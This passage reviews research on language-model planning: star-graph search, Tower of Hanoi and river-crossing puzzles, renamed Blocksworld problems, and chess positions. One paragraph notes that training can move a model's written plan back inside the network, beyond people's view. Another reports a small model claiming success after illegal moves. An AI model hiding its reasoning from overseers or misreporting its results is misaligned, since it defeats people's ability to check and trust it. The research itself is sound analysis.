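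Models trained on five-step paths could solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The network could therefore carry out a longer search than it could learn from final answers alone. A tester who saw only the models trained on eight-step paths would wrongly conclude that the network could not carry out eight steps in one pass.

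Many of the wrong answers on longer paths were nodes further along the correct branch, which supports this interpretation. For Qwen 2.5 7B, these made up 95% of the errors. In the example above, that would mean answering 1 instead of 5, as if the backward search had started correctly but stopped a step too soon.

Discovery also seems to depend partly on luck. GPT-4o learned to solve five-step graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not four, even though four branches should not be harder than ten.

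When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the goal, the large ones solved twenty-step graphs almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. Writing gave the models more computation, but the training also showed them the strategy, so the result does not show how much each helped. Another experiment separates these effects better. The small transformer first learned to write the backward path, and the researchers then removed the written steps one at a time as training continued. It eventually solved six-step problems in a single pass, twice the length it had learned without help. But this worked only on graphs with two branches. With three or more, it still failed beyond three steps, so the network may have been too small for those graphs.

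The exact numbers in the table are less secure than the distinction between discovery and execution. The amount of training differed greatly, from 100,000 graphs for the small transformer to 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter models and only 100 for GPT-4o. The definition of success is also lenient in one way and strict in another. Xu and colleagues convert accuracy on graphs with *k* branches to a measure called skill,

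skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A model passes a given length if its skill is significantly above 0 for at least one number of branches, which might be far from reliable performance. But the significance threshold is very strict, and GPT-5.4 saw only 100 graphs of each kind.

Without examples, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.96 at three steps, 0.86 at four, 0.46 at five and 0.19 at six. Six steps counts as a failure because the score didn't pass the threshold for any number of branches. But all five six-step scores were above 0, and together they are much too high to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's ability therefore seems to fade gradually with length, whereas the fine-tuned models fell from near-perfect to guessing when one step was added.

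Xu and colleagues see the limit as useful for safety, since a model that can't plan far ahead in a single pass has to write its plan where people can read it. But their own experiment with removing written steps suggests that further training can move at least part of a written strategy back inside the network.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning tokens relax the limit of a single pass, but models that use them can still fail. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could control:

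- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is available, and the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In checker jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row have to change places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
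- Blocks World is the block-stacking problem from the first section in a slightly different form.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better, and the reasoning models often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

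Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew but, more surprisingly, began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they had most of their token allowance left. Also surprisingly, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

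*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the experiments, partly because long solutions might not fit into the answer. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last two columns show the chance of a perfect solution if every move has the same small chance of error.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Perfect at 99.9% per move | Perfect at 99% per move |
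|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | Almost 0 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens prevents a model from listing every move only when the puzzle has 13 or more disks. Most models had collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, so the limit can't explain the main result. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short, and cites a rerun by a Twitter user in which a model wrote that the pattern continued, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may account for some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues had filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format, which may have removed some of the shortened ones.

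The table suggests another explanation. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so small errors add up quickly even if the model has learned the method. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small Qwen model without reasoning tokens, which had to solve a seven-disk tower in 127 moves. At move 23 the model tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept writing illegal moves and reported success at move 63, the length of the solution for six disks.

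A constant error rate does not explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate also would not explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models mostly succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized, so the result is not evidence of lookahead. It does show that the models had the method available, which fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that giving models the algorithm did not help. The models' difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was mostly in carrying out a known method, whereas the models trained on long star-graph paths failed to find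 a method.

The most serious objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that *N* pairs can cross in a boat that holds *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

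That invalidates the scores for six or more pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the model's answers were valid only up to about the fourth move. Neither the token limit nor a small error rate per move can explain this early failure, since the same model was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river-crossing examples of this size were rare in its training text.

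Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each next move, so a long solution may require no search, whereas Blocks World offers many possible moves at each point. The prompt also required the shortest solution, which is in general much harder to find than just any valid one, although the scoring program accepted either. A model could have used its reasoning to meet a requirement that did not affect its score.

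The experiments therefore remain good evidence that these 2025 models could not reliably carry out long procedures and also failed some short puzzles. They do not establish a fixed limit on what reasoning models can plan, and newer models have solved much harder planning problems. The Tower of Hanoi results in particular provide little evidence about lookahead, because a model can follow the rule for solving the puzzle without looking ahead.

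The models wrote less near the collapse, which shows that a model may not use all the computation a tester allows. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a larger reasoning budget improved a model's scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. A tester can have a model continue reasoning to see whether it failed because it stopped too soon.

### Pausing, writing and using a board

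People rarely have to plan under conditions like those of a single forward pass. Someone given the nine pairs of numbers from the star graph can draw the branches on paper, put a finger on 8 and trace the path back to 7. Finding the path after hearing the pairs read aloud once would be much harder. If psychologists let people draw but made the model answer immediately, the people might score higher only because they had paper.

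The Tower of Hanoi has the same problem, though less obviously. A person usually plays with real disks, so the pegs show the current position and an illegal move is easy to see. The models in Shojaee and colleagues' experiments had to keep track of the position in text and received no correction. To make the comparison fairer, an experimenter could have people dictate all 1,023 moves for ten disks without seeing any pegs, or give the model a simulator that reports the position after each move.

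The better version depends on the ability being studied. An experimenter studying unaided lookahead should take away the person's paper and the model's reasoning tokens. Even then the comparison is only approximate, because a person can pause before answering and nobody knows how many layers of a network correspond to a second of human thought.

Comparing people and models at a single time or token limit can be misleading. Testing both at several limits is more informative, as van Opheusden and colleagues did with people's thinking time in four-in-a-row. Suppose a model fails with no reasoning tokens but its score rises steadily as it is allowed more, and people improve in the same way with more time. Its failure without reasoning tokens would then be weak evidence of a difference in planning ability, since both may need longer to work out the answer.

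Experimenters should also apply the same rules about tools to people and models. Few people could recite the 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, but many programmers could write a short function that prints them.

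## What happens when a planning problem looks unfamiliar

A planning problem can be hard for a language model just because its words are unfamiliar. Training data includes many descriptions of people stacking blocks, so a correct Blocksworld plan might come from planning or from phrases that often appear together. Testers can try to tell which by replacing the usual names with unrelated words or random strings while keeping the problem the same. This is called an obfuscated task. It involves one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data.

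*PlanBench* renames the Blocksworld action "pick up" to "attack", "put down" to "succumb", "stack" to "overcome" and "unstack" to "feast". The table shows the six-move plan from the first section with these new names, and with the yellow, red and blue blocks as objects a, b and c.

| Ordinary plan | Renamed plan |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from red | Feast a from b |
| Put down yellow | Succumb a |
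| Pick up blue | Attack c |
| Stack blue on yellow | Overcome c from a |
| Pick up red | Attack b |
| Stack red on blue | Overcome b from c |

The facts are also renamed, so "yellow is on red" becomes "object a craves object b". The prompt still gives every rule in full.

Renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches through states by applying the rules. Let *f* be the function that replaces each old name with its new one. If action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′ by deleting and adding facts, as in the first section, the renamed action turns the renamed state into

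*f*(*s*′) = (*f*(*s*) \ *f*(del(*a*))) ∪ *f*(add(*a*)).

Every state and move in the old problem has exactly one counterpart in the new one, so the shortest plan still has six moves and the search is no larger.

A language model may depend on the names. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, give the example that "picking up" an object usually comes before "holding" it in ordinary text. After the renaming, a model can learn that connection only from the rules in the prompt.

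### Mystery Blocksworld

The idea comes from Mystery, a planning problem the computer scientist Drew McDermott created by disguising a task about delivering cargo with limited fuel. *PlanBench* had already tested language models on Blocksworld, so it disguised that instead and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. Its deceptive version uses misleading words like those in the table, and its randomized version uses meaningless strings.

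In early tests, GPT-4 did very poorly when the names in a problem were changed. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that, with no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, but only one with deceptive names and none with random ones. In *PlanBench*, GPT-4 solved 26 deceptive and 12 randomized problems out of 600. *PlanBench* concludes that the model probably solved ordinary problems by pattern matching, since changing the names should not have affected reasoning.

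*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that in 2024 the best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of ordinary problems, but no such model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The first large improvement came with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of ordinary problems, 52.8% with deceptive names and 37.3% with random strings as names. The researchers generated the random names in case the deceptive ones had leaked into the training data. The lower score on the random names does not show a leak, because the prompt format also changed.

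*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested the effect of renaming when models had to work out the state of a game after several moves. Averaged over 35 games, renaming lowered the scores only slightly. Dictionary words did the most harm, perhaps because their ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules, and random strings did the least. The earlier scores might suggest instead that random strings are harder than misleading words. The results may differ partly because this task requires a model to apply given moves but not to find a plan.

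The early Blocksworld studies also tested people. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 39 of 50 participants (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. But the participants were given the ordinary version, so their score can be compared with GPT-4's 35% on that version, not with its score of nearly zero on the renamed problems.

### A test on 360 new problems

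Mystery Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and plans of up to 16 moves. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp made a much harder test for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, or types of planning problem. The domains included Blocksworld, Sokoban, an elevator problem called Miconic, and Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches for children with allergies. Blocksworld problems could have up to 477 blocks. They then made a copy of every problem in which random strings replaced the names of all the actions, facts and objects.

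Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. A separate program checked the plans.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
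| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The best model solved almost as many renamed problems as the best classical planner, which had 30 minutes per problem. This overturns the conclusion researchers drew from the early Mystery Blocksworld results, at least for the strongest models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, which gave it more computation to work out what the names meant. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the limit could account for some of the 14 problems it lost. The score alone does not show how much more work the renaming caused.

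The model's written reasoning also showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never recognized the other four. It could tell, for instance, that a problem about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban even though every name was a random string. A model that recognizes Blocksworld can then use a method it has read about, such as first putting every block on the table.

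However, recognition does not seem to explain the high score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by seven both in the four domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If the model had depended on recalling the original domain, it should have lost far more in the second group. It may still have used a resemblance without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The results for individual domains are less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems after the renaming, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools to tighten nuts. Random names are unlikely to have helped, so chance can probably change a domain's score by several problems when a model has only one attempt at each. But DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld and only from 38 to 34 in Spanner, a difference too large to be explained by chance, so a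 model may depend on familiar names much more in one domain than in another.

### Common and rare chess positions

Renaming changes only the words in a problem. Chess allows a different kind of distribution shift, in which the rules and notation stay the same but the positions are unusual.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained common positions, each of which had occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong players. For the second set, software played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions absent from the database. The third set contained rare positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position in FEN, a one-line code for a chess board, and had to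 recommend a move.

| Percentage of illegal moves | Common | After random moves | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

(The GPT-5 figures are for moves in UCI notation, and the others are for standard chess notation.)

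Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on illegal moves than on weak ones, because the rules for legal moves are the same on every board, even if a strong move may be harder to find on a strange one. They conclude that the models do not apply these rules reliably in unfamiliar positions.

Claude's 72% also reflects a limit on the length of its answers. Pleiss and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, which was plenty for the move and short explanation they requested. But Claude often began by reasoning in ordinary text, and it ran out of tokens on 200 of the 500 rare positions, one position in the second set and none of the common ones. They counted a truncated answer as an illegal move if it didn't contain a legal one.

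To separate the two causes, they recalculated the rate without the truncated answers. It fell from 72.0% to 54.3% on the rare positions and hardly changed on the others. They caution that the remaining 300 positions are not a random sample, since Claude may have written more when a position was harder. Of the 360 answers scored as illegal, about 197 were truncated and 163 were not. Assuming that every truncated answer would have ended in a legal move gives a safer lower limit of about 33%, which is still 15 times the rate on common positions. The token limit therefore explains much of the drop, but not all of it.

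The player to move was also in check in 54% of the rare positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check has to deal with it immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the rare boards. When Pleiss and colleagues looked only at positions without a check, every model still made illegal moves more often on rare boards than on those reached by random moves, but the increase was smaller. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 32.7% to 51.7%.

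Unfamiliarity therefore probably contributes to the errors, but the experiment cannot show how much. The researchers acknowledge that a position unlike any in human play will also differ in its pieces and tactics. Renaming a Blocksworld problem is a cleaner test because the required moves stay the same.

With more reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on rare boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%, which is hard to explain if it could only recall moves from familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning mostly amplifies memorization, because each 1,000 reasoning tokens improved move quality by 22.5% on common positions but only 3.8% on rare ones. That measure exaggerates the difference because GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens on the rare boards. In total, reasoning reduced the average loss from weak and illegal moves by 77% on common positions and 65% on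 rare ones.

Some failures on unfamiliar boards start with misreading the position. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to score chess positions without pawns, then to score the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation should not affect who is winning, yet no model gave scores within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected a rotated position as illegal, and 818 of these answers cited an extra king, although each side had exactly one. A model that misreads the position this way has failed before it compares any moves. Five of the six models were not using a reasoning mode, so the result is weak evidence about models that check the board in writing.

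Training on a narrow set of positions can also make a chess network look more capable than it is. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small networks to name the best move in a position. One learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and found 81.7% of the correct moves in new checkmate puzzles. Another learned from games between chess programs and found 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal. Tang interprets the puzzle network's success as pattern matching.

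The scores make the comparison look stronger than it is, because the second network had about 55,000 training positions, less than half a percent of the other's total, and may have had too little data to learn the rules. The puzzle network had not seen the test positions either, so it must have learned something that applied to new puzzles of the same kind. Testing it on ordinary games would have shown better how far that ability extended.

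### Two explanations for a drop

A model's worse performance on unfamiliar material has two possible explanations, which predict different results. The model may have a planning mechanism that the new input fails to engage (masking), or it may never have had one and may have succeeded earlier by relying on stored associations between familiar words and moves (mimicry).

| | Working mechanism, blocked input | Stored associations only |
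|---|---|---|
| Partial drops | The model still solves many problems when every name is new, even in domains it does not recognize | The score falls close to zero when every name is new, unless the model recognizes the domain |
| Added reasoning | Working out the names in writing recovers much of the lost score | Extra writing helps little, unless it leads back to a familiar problem |
| Practice with the new names | A glossary or a few examples help, including on problems unlike the examples | The model needs a lot of practice and improves mainly on similar problems |

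In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured a partial drop by giving Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems with different proportions of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones. Its success rate was 67.5% with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three-quarters and 40.0% with all of them. With so few problems, only the overall decline is reliable.

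The gradual decline does not favor either explanation, because a model can still get some of the moves from stored associations when half the familiar names remain. The result with every name replaced is more useful, because a model that depended only on the names should have failed nearly every problem. But none of the problems required more than ten moves, and the model may have recognized Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 problems in domains it did not recognize, which is much stronger evidence of a method that works without familiar names.

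GPT-4.1's results fit the second explanation better. It solved only 20 ordinary problems, so even a small extra difficulty could have made it fail many of them. But if its score had fallen by the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1's, it would have solved about 12 renamed problems instead of none.

A model trained specifically on planning problems gives a similar result. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that its fine-tuned planner produced no valid plans for renamed Blocksworld problems and kept using the original action names. This looks like a stored habit, but the paper also suggests that the model may have linked the disguised problem to the original one. A tester could check by translating the model's answers into the new names and seeing whether the plans work. If they did, the score of zero would mostly reflect the model's failure to use the new names.

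The results for o1-preview and GPT-5 suggest that added reasoning helps, but it doesn't always close the gap. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check each move of its own plan and try again if it found a mistake. Its score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on ordinary Blocksworld and from 22.3% to 37.8% on the deceptively renamed version. When a program that never made mistakes did the checking, the scores were 91.5% and 37.3%. Even with reliable feedback, the model failed on most of the renamed problems, so its main difficulty there was producing a correct plan rather than noticing that a plan was wrong.

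Bohnet and colleagues usually included 16 solved problems in their prompts, so their experiments also offer some evidence about the effect of practice. Gemini 1.5 Pro still solved fewer than half as many deceptive problems as ordinary ones before it began checking its plans, so a few examples were evidently not enough for this 2024 model. A better test of practice would train one copy of a model on short problems with new names and another on the same problems with ordinary names, then give both copies longer problems. If the new names had only made the input hard to read, the first copy should catch up quickly and also do well on the longer problems.

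*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* proposed a more direct test: telling a model which new name stood for which old one. If the model could combine translating with planning, its scores on the original and renamed problems should become much closer.

In Obadinma and Zhu's experiments, replacing the names in Blocksworld problems with random English words lowered DeepSeek-R1's success from 89% to 56%, and names chosen to be especially difficult lowered it to 33%. The researchers then asked the model itself to work out what each difficult name meant. In a simple task about walking to an object in a grid, it recovered most of the meanings, even for the names that had caused the most failures, and it planned well again once the researchers rewrote the problems with its translations. The results for Blocksworld were similar, though the translations were somewhat less accurate.

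This is good evidence that the input was the obstacle. The model could extract what it needed from the rules but often failed to when it was also trying to plan. The experiment does not show how the model solved the translated problems. They used ordinary words again, so stored associations could have helped. To rule that out, a tester would need to see the model solve problems in the new vocabulary without turning them back into familiar ones.

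Both explanations may be right, but about different models or about the same model in different domains. An average score can also mix problems a model solved by planning with problems it recognized. If GPT-4 had a general planning mechanism that did not depend on names, it is hard to explain why its score fell from 210 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 245 to 231, which is hard to explain by stored associations alone.

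### How people reason with unfamiliar content

*PlanBench* assumes that real reasoning should work equally well whatever names a problem uses. Human reasoning often fails that standard, because people reason better or worse about the same logical problem depending on what it is about. Psychologists call this a content effect.

The best-known example is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. In a 1982 experiment by Griggs and Cox, none of 40 students solved an abstract version, but 29 of 40 solved it when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

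Familiar content can also mislead. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. The participants accepted 71% of the invalid conclusions that were believable, but only 56% of the valid conclusions that were unbelievable. Misleading names may cause a similar conflict in a language model when the ordinary meaning of "feast" interferes with the word's role in the problem.

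Few psychologists would conclude from these errors that people cannot reason at all, so a drop in performance on unfamiliar content is not enough to show that a model can't either. But the experiments do not prove that people have a general reasoning mechanism that unfamiliar content blocks. Some psychologists think people do well on the drinking problem because they have learned to handle rules about permission, which would make this ability closer to a stored skill. The drops in human performance therefore have the same two possible explanations as the drops in models.

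The closest human equivalent to a renamed planning task may be a 1985 study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon. They disguised the Tower of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle, as stories about monsters and globes. The possible moves corresponded exactly, yet people took 16 times as long on some versions as on others. The researchers attributed much of the difficulty to learning the new rules and keeping them in mind. Once people could plan two moves together, they usually finished quickly. This fits the prediction for a working mechanism with blocked input, because practice with the new rules allowed people to plan. However, the disguises changed more than the names, and some of the new rules were harder to picture.

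Pleiss and colleagues argue that unfamiliar material should slow people down without making them break the rules. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which chess players had to spot a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. When letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces, the players took longer, but both experts and novices still erred less than 1% of the time. The experiment only weakly supports a comparison with the models, because spotting one pattern is much easier than choosing a move on a board full of randomly placed pieces.

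A fair comparison of people and models on Mystery Blocksworld would give both the same renamed rules. It would let people use paper if the model could use reasoning tokens, and it would record how long people took and what errors they made.

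## Success without looking ahead

A model can solve a planning problem worded in an unfamiliar way without looking ahead. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes the extreme case of a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to whatever someone types.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every one in which one side's replies make sense, and a machine that uses the list to talk to a judge. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and replies with the next line. After the judge responds, it does the same with the conversations that match everything so far. The machine would answer sensibly for the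 whole hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

A planning machine of this kind would store a plan for every combination of starting position and goal. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, giving about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, and an ordinary computer could store a plan for each. The Mystery Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks. Twenty blocks have about 3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, so there are about 10⁴¹ pairs, far too many to store. Recall could therefore explain success on small, well-known problems but is unlikely to explain it on large new ones.

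### A rule that always works in Blocksworld

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 new Blocksworld problems from a set with up to 477 blocks, so it must have had some method. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the written reasoning of Google's Gemini models shows that they often used a well-known rule of thumb:

1. Unstack every block and put it on the table.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up.

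The rule never fails. Every tower has a top block to remove, and the table has room for it. Once all the blocks are on the table, nothing is on top of any of them, so the solver can pick up whichever one the goal requires next. If *n* blocks stand in *t* towers at the start and *g* towers in the goal (counting a single block as a tower), the plan takes

2(*n* − *t*) + 2(*n* − *g*) moves.

The solver needs no lookahead. In the first stage it only has to detect that one block is on another, and in the second it reads the next block from the goal.

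In the tower problem from the first section, the rule produces the six-move plan shown there, which is also the shortest. A correct answer to that problem is therefore not evidence of lookahead. If blue had already been on yellow, with red beside them, the shortest plan would have taken two moves, but the rule would still have taken six.

A small improvement makes the rule harder to detect. The solver can leave a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already in their final places. Any plan has to move every other block at least once, and the improved rule moves each of them at most twice, so its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest plan. A fairly short plan is therefore not good evidence of search either.

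The test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* accepted any valid plan, so unstacking everything was a sensible choice. The models did particularly well in domains with repetitive actions. In Spanner, for instance, someone who picks up every tool along the way will have enough at the end, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, Gemini solved 15 and the best classical planner solved 22. But Gemini beat that planner by 25 to 21 in Floortile, where robots painting a floor can also trap themselves, so simple rules may not explain all of its success.

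### What the shortest plans rule out

Counting the moves can show whether a model is unstacking everything. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) counted Gemini 3 Pro's moves in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. In most of their problems, the model had to dig blocks out of different towers and stack them in a given order.

The easiest problem in the "Grand Challenge" set had 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16. Clearing those ten takes 20 moves and placing block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 moves, and Gemini found one of that length. A plan that unstacked every tower first would take 90.

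| Problems | Attempted | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers: one buried block, towers of up to about 1,000 | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Grand Challenge: more towers, taller towers and more goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Harvest: one goal block in every tower | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest: two goal blocks in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini failed most of these problems, but in the first two sets every valid plan was as short as possible. It can't have been unstacking everything there. It may still have been using a better rule, because Bohnet and colleagues designed most of their problems so that a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

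2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

A solver can achieve that length by clearing only the blocks in the way and then stacking the goal blocks in order. It has to work out what covers block 3 before it makes its first move, which is a kind of lookahead, but it never has to compare plans.

In the Interleaved Harvest problems, this better rule no longer gives the shortest plan. For that, the solver has to move some goal blocks straight onto the new tower while it is still uncovering others. Most of Gemini's valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it reverted to a less efficient way of clearing towers.

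The lengths of Gemini's plans suggest that it went back to unstacking everything. The towers were between five and eight blocks high. If they averaged 6.5 blocks, unstacking everything from *N* towers and then building the goal would take about 15*N* − 2 moves. That gives 238 moves for 16 towers, 358 for 24 and 508 for 34, and Gemini's plans had 236, 356 and 510. Its other overlong plans are within 11% of the estimate. But it found the shortest plan for two large problems, one with 144 goal blocks, so it did not always unstack everything.

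Bohnet and colleagues favor the explanation that the model simulates the problem, tracking which facts hold after each move. Their evidence includes summaries of the model's reasoning, in which it traced the blocks above each goal block. They also cite the length of that reasoning, which was about 47 tokens per move in successful plans. But a model that repeated a fixed pattern would also write a roughly constant amount per move, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a pattern.

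### Stored search in chess

A system can also learn from the results of another system's search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in each position from a set of 10 million online chess games. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds per move, which came to about 24 years of computing time for 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. During play, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

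The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero, a well-known chess system, using search. Recall can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Yet Ruoss and colleagues write that their system "cannot explicitly plan ahead".

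The network's difficulty in finishing won games looks like the lack of a plan, but it is poor evidence about lookahead. The researchers had labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network had no reason to learn that a three-move checkmate was better than a five-move one. In a winning position, it sometimes started the longer checkmate when the shorter one was available. With no record of its earlier choices, it could then switch to a different way of winning on the next move, and sometimes it failed to win at all. When the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them.

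*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a paper on a rival chess network, describes this kind of training as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer (2024). But the network could have learned to recognize patterns that usually go with a high evaluation, or it could have learned to do some of the search itself as information passes through its layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81.3%, while 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers allow more steps of search, but they also allow a network to recognize more complicated patterns. (Jenner and colleagues did find lookahead in a different chess network, by examining its activations.)

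High puzzle scores don't require written reasoning either. After training on the larger of two datasets that included puzzles, Tang's small chess network gave the correct first move in 70.3% of puzzles, with answers about ten tokens long. A language model with 160 times as many parameters, which wrote out its reasoning, scored 53.6% on a different sample of the same kinds of puzzle.

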